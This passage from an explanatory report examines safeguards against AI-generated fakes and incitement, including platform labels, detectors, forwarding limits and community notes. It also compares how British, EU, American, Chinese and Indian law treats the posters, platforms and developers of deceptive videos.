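| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

Labelling seems to be improving, but the audits used different tools and the second was small. Labelling also varied by tool. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reports that YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

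They also downloaded their posts to see which marks remained. Most of the original provenance data was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find their signals. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. Someone who saves a clip from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass on a file without its credentials, even if the first platform labelled it.

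Platforms labelled AI-generated content less often in ordinary posts than in the test files. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts using search terms such as "flood" and "war", and examined 500 closely. The deepfakes they identified on such sensitive subjects had a median of 160,000 views, and platforms had labelled only 33% of them. The test files came straight from the generator, whereas many real posts had probably passed through other apps or come from tools that add no mark.

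Even a correct label may be easy to miss, because Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs only in the post's description. Labels can also be wrong, and during a riot, an AI label on genuine footage could discredit a witness. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal an AI label on their own work.

### Detectors and false alarms

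Detectors are designed to recognise unmarked fakes from traces in the content, such as unnatural textures or movement. They often do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and badly on new ones. When Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, the detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test sets. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them.

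As with suspicious voters, most of a detector's alarms can be false while fakes are rare, even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose that 1 clip in 100 is fake, and that the detector catches 95% of fakes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 95% of genuine clips (its *specificity*). Among 10,000 clips:

fakes flagged: 95% of 100 = 95

genuine clips flagged: 5% of 9,900 = 495

share of flagged clips that are fake: 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

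Raising the detector's sensitivity to 99.9% increases the share of flagged clips that are fake only to 17%. Raising its specificity to 99.9% instead increases that share to 91%, because false alarms fall from 495 to about 10. If half the clips were fake, about 95% of those the original detector flagged would be fake. Platforms can therefore use detectors to decide which suspicious clips a person should check first, but labelling every flagged clip automatically would mislead viewers. The same arithmetic applies to messages about violence, since few people who voice violent thoughts go on to attack anyone.

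An AI detector also doesn't show whether a clip incites anyone. Platforms use separate systems to flag hateful or violent content, and these often give different results. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a test by Fasching and Lelkes with 1.3 million generated sentences. Some systems classified any slur as harmful, even in a positive sentence, while others seemed to classify sentences by their overall sentiment.

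### Slowing the spread in a crisis

In an emergency, a platform can slow the spread of all content without first deciding which items are false. WhatsApp did this after rumours about child kidnappers led to mob killings in India in 2018. It limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and later applied the limit worldwide. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp said the spread of such messages then fell by 70%.

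Small limits on forwarding can make a large difference over a few hours. If everyone who receives a rumour forwards it to three new people within an hour, the sixth round reaches 3⁶ = 729 people for each person who started it. If a limit halves the rate to 1.5, the sixth round reaches about 11. The rumour still grows, but police and reporters have more time to check it. De Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019) also found in simulations of WhatsApp that limits delayed messages considerably but did not stop the most viral ones.

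Facebook took a broader approach around the 2020 US election by temporarily changing how it ranked posts. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter. They compared feeds before and after the changes, so the election itself may have affected the result. There is no good evidence on whether Facebook's changes or WhatsApp's limits reduce violence. Both measures can also delay accurate warnings, which people need most in a crisis.

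Governments sometimes go further and shut down the internet or social media. The outages in Germany cut the link between Facebook and attacks on refugees, but a shutdown during unrest may work differently. Jan Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns in India tended to accompany more violent protest, perhaps because peaceful protest depends more on communication. Limits on forwarding are a more cautious first step, since people can still find out whether their families are safe.

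### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Fake crowds need a different safeguard, because each post may be harmless. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are human without giving their names. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential. The person's phone can then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website receives a code unique to that person and site, so it can limit how many accounts each person opens. Websites cannot compare these codes to track someone across sites.

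The scheme would make large networks more expensive to run. The operator in Anthropic's report who managed about 300 fake influencers would have needed about 300 people's credentials. But that might not stop a state. If people rented out their credentials for a hypothetical $50 each, 300 would cost $15,000, a small part of the budget for the largest project that Rybar's ChatGPT user planned.

A credential shows that a person controls the account, not that the person wrote the post or believes it. An issuer could also refuse credentials to a minority, and dissidents may not trust a state's promise of anonymity. Websites could reduce those risks by accepting several issuers and using the credential only to give verified accounts more reach. No large field trial has tested whether this reduces covert campaigns.

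In November 2025, X introduced a simpler check by showing the country where an account is based. Users soon found popular accounts about American politics that seemed to operate from abroad. The locations are sometimes wrong, and people can disguise them with software, but they give readers some evidence about who runs an account.

### What AI labels do to belief

A visible label may have the unintended effect of making people doubt true content. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Many people assumed "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

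Labels may not be enough to stop false content from influencing people. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, with a warning that the video was fake. The confession still influenced many viewers' judgments of guilt, including those of some viewers who had believed the warning.

Rijsbosch and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, find mixed results. Some experiments suggest that labels help people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. In others, people became more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label, presumably because they took its absence as a sign that the content was real. This makes partial labelling risky. In an invented example, a label lowers belief in a fake by 10 points, while seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 3 points. If platforms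 label a third of fakes, the average change is:

(⅓ × −10) + (⅔ × 3) ≈ −1.3 points

If they label only a fifth, the average becomes +0.4, and the labels do more harm than good. The break-even point is 23%. These figures leave out the harm of lowering belief in true content illustrated with AI.

Labelling a reported event as false would be more useful in a riot than labelling a picture as AI-generated. The first kind of label would also work for old footage with a false caption. But software cannot apply it by reading a watermark, because someone has to find out what happened.

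### Warnings before and corrections after

Sometimes officials can warn people before a fake appears. In early March 2022, Ukraine's government said that Russia might release a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering. About two weeks later, hackers put one on a Ukrainian news site. Zelensky quickly denied it in a video, and there is no sign that Ukrainian troops surrendered because of it. The fake was crude, so the warning may have made little difference, but officials had prepared people for a specific false claim without telling them to distrust all video.

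General warnings teach people to spot manipulative methods such as scapegoating or emotional language. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short films about these methods as YouTube advertisements, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising them on average. That is a useful gain for such a cheap measure, but the researchers asked only one question, usually within a day, and did not measure whether viewers later believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

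John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warnings about deepfakes led people to disbelieve real political videos without making them better at spotting fakes. That disbelief would strengthen the liar's dividend. Researchers testing a warning should include genuine clips, because otherwise general suspicion can look like better judgement.

Fact-checks work well on people who read them. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested them in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain and found that they reduced belief in false claims by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effect was still detectable more than two weeks later.

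Community notes attach corrections to misleading posts, which helps the corrections reach people who see the false claim. On X, volunteers write notes and rate one another's. A note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to control the notes, but raters take time to agree and sometimes never do. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 209 of those posts, X was not showing the notes to all users.

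Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46%, but reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12%, because much of the sharing had already happened. Thomas Renault and colleagues (2024) put the average delay before a note appeared at about 15 hours.

A simple model gives a similar result. Suppose that half of a post's eventual reposts come in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on, and that a note halves all later reposts:

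note after 15 hours: 18% of reposts still to come, so the note prevents 9%

note after 2 hours: 79% still to come, so the note prevents 40%

Speed therefore matters at least as much as persuasiveness. In 2025, X began letting AI programs draft notes, which could save time, although people still have to rate the notes.

There can be little time to correct a rumour, as in Southport. The mosque was attacked about a day after the killings, so a note with a 15-hour delay could have appeared before the attack. But by then X users had repeated the false name too often for volunteers to correct every post. Officials denied the fake Pentagon explosion much faster. Police and local authorities could prepare for the next rumour by agreeing who may confirm or deny basic facts, and by giving platforms a contact who answers at night.

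| Safeguard | Harm addressed | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Propaganda and incitement written on request | Models complied with 9% to 91% of state propaganda requests | Users can switch to a more compliant model |
| Monitoring, bans and police referrals | Covert campaigns and attacks by users | Over 200 referrals in one quarter, with few known outcomes | New accounts and open-weight models |
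| Provenance data (C2PA) | Deception about a file's origin | Reliable when present, but platforms often remove it | A missing record reveals nothing |
| Watermarks (SynthID) | Deception about a file's origin | Signals survived upload in a small audit | Works only for participating tools, and poorly on short text |
| Detectors | Unmarked fakes | Much weaker on new fakes than on old test sets | False alarms when fakes are rare |
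| Limits on sharing | Fast-moving rumours and incitement | WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages | Unknown effect on violence |
| Proof of personhood | Fake crowds | No large field trial against covert campaigns | Rented credentials and excluded users |
| AI labels | Deception by realistic fakes | Mixed results in experiments | Less trust in true labelled content |
| Advance warnings | Deception by expected fakes or familiar methods | About 5% better recognition of manipulative methods | Can increase doubt about real footage |
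| Fact-checks and community notes | False beliefs | Notes cut later reposts by 46% | Often too late to stop most sharing |

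## What does the law forbid or require?

Many of these safeguards began as voluntary measures, but the law now requires some of them. Legislators can regulate the person who posts generated content, the label on it, the platform that carries it, or the company that built the model.

Suppose someone uses a video model during a riot to fabricate a clip of a mob beating a bus driver to death, and posts it as real. As of December 2026, a person who did this to frighten people could go to prison in Britain, China or India, but might break no law in the United States. In most of these places the developer's main duty, if it has one, is to mark the file as AI-generated, though China and India require more.

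### The person who posts the video

In Britain, section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, in force since January 2024, makes it an offence for someone to send information they know to be false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. The maximum sentence is six months in prison. The offence applies whether or not the sender used AI. People who share someone else's post also count as senders, but they too must know that it is false and intend harm.

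Two cases from the 2024 riots show how much depends on what the sender knew. Lewis Silkin's *Riots, honeytraps and the Online Safety Act* (2024) reports that a man received three months in prison for a video falsely claiming that far-right rioters were chasing him. He must have known that the claim was false. Herren's *Mother accused of sparking Southport riots by posting fake attacker name* describes the arrest of a woman who had reposted the false name of the Southport attacker, adding that there would be "hell to pay" if it was true. Police later dropped the case for lack of evidence. Because she wrote "if", it would have been hard to prove that she knew the name was false.

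The offence would therefore not cover most people who shared the bus driver video, because they probably believed it. It would also not cover many foreign accounts, because it applies to posts from abroad only when they are made by people who normally live in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, or by companies based there.

A hateful caption could bring a heavier penalty under an older law, which forbids publishing material intended to stir up racial hatred, whether or not it is false. The offence carries up to seven years in prison. During the same riots, a man pleaded guilty to it after posting about setting fire to hotels.

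In the EU, a person's liability for what they post depends mainly on national law. France's 1881 press law sets a fine of up to €45,000 for publishing false news in bad faith, if the news disturbs the peace or is likely to. China's Criminal Law sets a sentence of up to three years for inventing a report of a disaster, epidemic or police emergency and spreading it online, if this seriously disrupts public order. The sentence can be up to seven years if the consequences are serious.

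India's criminal code also allows up to three years in prison for false reports that are likely to alarm the public and lead people to commit offences against public order. Prosecutors need not prove that the person who posted the report wanted this to happen, but someone who reasonably believed the report and shared it in good faith has a defence.

### Why American law protects most false political speech

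The First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to have received a military medal. According to Stras (2026) in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, false political speech loses its protection if it falls into a long-established category such as defamation or fraud, which requires a victim who relied on the lie. Other laws against false political speech must pass *strict scrutiny*: the state must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to.

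The Minnesota law in that case failed the court's test. Within 60 days of an election, it banned statements that the speaker knew were materially false and intended to stop someone from voting. A campaign group wanted to argue that people released from prison but still under supervision could not vote, which contradicted a state statute but had some basis in the state constitution. The appeal judges ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the group. They pointed out that the state had contact details for everyone under supervision and could tell them their rights directly. The law also punished people for discouraging eligible voters but not for encouraging ineligible ones.

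The main test of a law on political deepfakes began with a parody video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and in September signed two laws against deceptive election content. Kohls sued within minutes, according to his lawyers' account in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

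One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received a materially deceptive video of a candidate sue for damages if the video was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Parody was exempt only if it carried a large disclaimer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) gives Judge John Mendez's reasons for ruling against it. He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them, but found several faults in the law:

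- It covered fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that might help one, so it favoured one viewpoint.
- It did not require that anyone had been deceived or harmed.
- Voters could not know in advance what was "likely to harm" a candidate. Even the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody broke the law.
- The disclaimer would fill the whole screen in many videos, and would "kill the joke".

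Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when, where or how to vote. The Minnesota decision a year later makes it less certain that even such a law would survive, although that case concerned a disputed legal question, not a plainly wrong polling date. Mendez's order protects only the people and organisations that sued from enforcement of AB 2839, but anyone else the state pursued could make the same arguments.

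A different Minnesota law, aimed specifically at election deepfakes, remains in force. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports that appeal judges refused to suspend it in February, for reasons largely unrelated to free speech. One challenger, Kohls, labels his videos as parody, so the law did not apply to him. The other, a state legislator who had shared his Harris video without the label, had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months to sue. The courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

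Maryland became the 30th state to regulate election deepfakes, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* reports that of the 28 state laws in place in January 2026, more than half applied only for a set period before an election, and most exempted material with a disclosure.

These laws would not normally cover the bus driver video, because it shows no candidate. An American who posted it could face up to five years in prison under a federal law against hoaxes. That law covers false but believable reports of certain serious crimes, such as bombings and terrorist attacks, but a beating in the street might not qualify. If the video showed a real, identifiable person as one of the attackers, that person could sue for defamation. A caption demanding immediate revenge might also meet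 the *Brandenburg* test for incitement. If none of these applied, the First Amendment would probably protect the person who posted it.

### Laws that require labels

Labelling laws avoid some of these problems because they let people publish a fake as long as it carries a mark. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text, and requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The marking duty now covers those older systems too. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business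 federation.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code on how developers can meet these duties. This code is separate from the one for general-purpose models, which covers harmful manipulation.

The AI Act's disclosure duty has a large gap because it excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who made the bus driver video on their own phone would probably not have to label it, although a political party or a news site would. The Act is more lenient toward satire than AB 2839 was, because the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment of an obviously satirical or artistic work.

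China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, also cover private users. Developers must add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data, and people who post generated content must declare it. Platforms then check each file and choose one of three notices:

| What the platform finds | What viewers see |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | This is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares the content | This may be AI-generated |
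| Neither, but the platform detects other signs of AI | This is suspected to be AI-generated |

Grading the notices is a sensible way to handle uncertain detection. A user can ask the developer for a file without the visible label, but the developer must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The record would help police find whoever made the bus driver video, but it would also help them identify an anonymous critic who used AI to make a cartoon of an official.

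India introduced compulsory labels and provenance data for AI-generated content in February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The final rules were narrower than the first draft because the government excluded routine and good-faith uses of AI, as Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* explains.

### What platforms must do

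A platform that hosts the bus driver video must decide what to do while the riot is still going on. India gives platforms the least time to act. They must remove unlawful content within three hours of receiving a takedown notice, whether or not AI made it. The limit used to be 36 hours, according to Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). A platform that misses the deadline can lose its legal immunity for what its users post.

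There is a good reason for haste. If half of a post's remaining reposts occur every six hours, as in the earlier example of community notes, removal makes the following difference:

removed after 3 hours: 71% of reposts still to come

removed after 36 hours: 1.6% still to come

The real benefit would be smaller, because the three hours start when the notice arrives and officials may take most of a day to send one.

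The EU's Digital Services Act relies more on general duties for platforms than on orders to remove particular posts. A platform can become liable for illegal content if it knows about the content and does not act quickly, but the Act does not make false content illegal. At least once a year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose to elections, public debate and public security. They must then reduce those risks, for example by changing how they recommend posts or marking deepfakes. Outside auditors check their work, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

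This approach suits slow or cumulative harm better than a takedown order, since the Commission can question a recommendation system without finding a single illegal post. But compliance is much harder to judge. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It did not settle how much a platform must do about false videos during a riot.

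American law gives platforms much more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. California's second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held in its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) that Section 230 overrides the law. California appealed, and X's lawyers at Cahill (2026) filed their answer in March 2026.

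British law is closer to Europe's. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content on their services and remove such content quickly once they know about it. The bus driver video would count as illegal only if the platform had reason to think the poster knew it was false and intended harm, which a moderator can seldom tell from a clip.

### Does the developer answer for the video?

Article 5 of the AI Act probably does not apply here, although it sounds like the part most relevant to developers. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

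This more closely describes a chatbot built to manipulate its users than a video tool whose user deceives other people. Even for chatbots, the requirement to show significant harm is hard to meet. Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income barely changed users' opinions, and it would be hard to show that so small a change harmed anyone.

For the bus driver video, a developer in the EU would therefore be liable mainly for failing to mark the video as AI-generated. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Someone injured in the riot could try to claim under it, but would have to prove that the video model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation would be very difficult to prove because the poster and the attackers made their own decisions.

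China gives the developer more responsibility. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a company that offers a model to the public has the legal responsibilities of an online content producer. If the company discovers illegal output, it must stop generating that output, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. India's rules also cover services that let users create synthetic media. These services must take reasonable technical steps to prevent unlawful output, including deceptive depictions of events that never happened.

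In the United States, it is unsettled whether developers are liable for what their models generate. Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided, but it may not cover a video model's output, because the model creates the images itself, even if a user asks for them. Without that protection, an injured person would still need a legal claim, such as negligence, and proof that the developer's conduct caused the injury. In 2025 a judge in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over a false answer from ChatGPT, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

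| Place | Person who posts the video | Platform | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, taking France as the example | Fine of up to €45,000 if they acted in bad faith and threatened the peace | Must act on illegal content it knows about; the largest must also reduce risks to public security | Must mark the file |
| Britain | Up to six months if they knew it was false and intended harm | Must remove it if it is illegal | Probably not liable |
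| China | Up to three years, or seven if the consequences are serious | Must check for AI and label it | Has the responsibilities of a content producer |
| India | Up to three years if it was likely to cause alarm and disorder | Three hours to obey a takedown notice | Must try to prevent deceptive output |
| United States | Often protected, unless it is a hoax, incitement or defamation | Protected by Section 230 | Unsettled |

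Legislators have been more willing to target developers over sexual images. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of real people, with only one legislator voting against. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, and a judge twice refused to block it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The judge saw the late challenge as a sign that xAI did not face irreparable harm. The EU has also banned AI systems designed to make such images without consent.

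Developers can recognise a request to undress a real person, and the result harms that person no matter who sees it. But a video of a mob attacking a bus driver could be a scene from a film. It becomes dangerous when someone presents it as real during a riot, and the developer cannot see how the video is used. Banning the generation of such scenes would block a great deal of harmless fiction, so it makes more sense to hold the person who posts the video responsible.

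### The free-speech objection

Critics of these laws argue that governments are poor judges of truth, particularly in a crisis. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading false rumours after he warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. They withdrew the reprimand after his death. During a riot, a law against false alarms could easily lead police to punish the first witness to a real killing for posting a video of it, if officials who have not yet confirmed the video call it fake.

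Officials also have a motive to use such laws against critics. In 2023 India's government gave itself the power to have a state fact-checking unit identify false or misleading online content about the government's work, but the Bombay High Court struck down the rule the following year. Police in Ujjain had accounts blocked before they knew who had made the inflammatory material. California passed its laws soon after its governor denounced a parody of a politician from his own party.

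Vague wording makes the danger worse because people cannot tell what is legal. The parody makers in the Kohls case faced a law whose defenders could not say whether it covered the video that inspired the law. Someone who might have to pay damages and legal fees has good reason not to publish a joke.

Short deadlines also encourage platforms to remove lawful posts. A company that wants to keep its costs down should remove a post whenever:

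chance it is unlawful × cost of leaving it up > chance it is lawful × cost of removing it

If, for example, leaving up an unlawful post cost a platform €100,000 in penalties and removing a lawful one cost it €100 in complaints and lost advertising, the platform would save money by removing any post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. It could make fewer mistakes by reviewing each post carefully, but a three-hour deadline leaves little time for this, and no moderator could apply the Rabat threshold to thousands of posts in an afternoon.

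France's Constitutional Council accepted this argument in 2020. It struck down most of a law that would have given platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal hate speech after a user reported it, and one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order. The council thought platforms would remove whatever people reported, whether or not it was illegal. India's deadline is longer than one hour but covers a much wider range of content.

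### Narrow offences and independent review

Supporters of regulation can answer much of this by pointing to narrower laws. The British offence applies only to people who know a message is false and intend harm, which protects satirists, mistaken witnesses and people who pass on a rumour they believe. Prosecutors seem to use it sparingly. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that opposes the offence, cites official figures showing 23 prosecutions for false communications among 292 people charged under the Act's communications offences. But the woman arrested over the Southport name said police held her for a day and a half, so even a narrow offence can frighten people who have not committed it.

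A law can also be limited to facts that people can check, such as whether a mob killed a bus driver on a certain street last night, rather than whether a video harms a candidate's chances. In *Alvarez*, Justice Stephen Breyer thought laws against false reports of terrorist attacks and other catastrophes were easier to defend because they tend to require a direct and serious risk of harm. A fake video of the bus driver's killing would fit that reasoning well if the poster knew it was fake and showed it to an angry crowd.

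The usual American remedy is to answer lies with the truth. That works reasonably well for lies about who may vote, for example, where the state has weeks to contact the people affected. It is much less convincing in a riot, where corrections often come too late. Even so, a quick correction from the bus company, showing the driver alive on camera, might do more good than a prosecution months later.

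Independent review could reduce the risk of abuse in the hours in between. A regulator could ask a platform to stop recommending the video and limit its forwarding, without deleting it. These restrictions would end after 48 hours unless a judge extended them after hearing from the person who posted the video. The government would have to publish every request, so that journalists could check whether it had targeted false reports or embarrassing ones. This would still interfere with speech before a court had ruled, and American judges might well reject it. Stras objected to the Minnesota law partly because an order against a speaker could last until after the election. A fixed time limit would address at least that objection.

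The law could also make wrongful removal more expensive. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post, and lets users appeal to the platform and then to an independent body. If a successful appeal cost the platform in the example above €10,000, the platform would save money by keeping any post with less than about a 9% chance of being unlawful, up from 0.1%. Appeals take too long to restore a genuine video during the riot, but they give platforms a reason to be more careful next time.

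The free-speech objection is therefore strong against rules that combine vague wording, short deadlines and orders from officials, as India's do. It is weaker against punishing someone who fakes a video of a killing to frighten or enrage a crowd. But a law that narrow would not cover the thousands of people who believe the video and share it, so it could do little to stop the spread.
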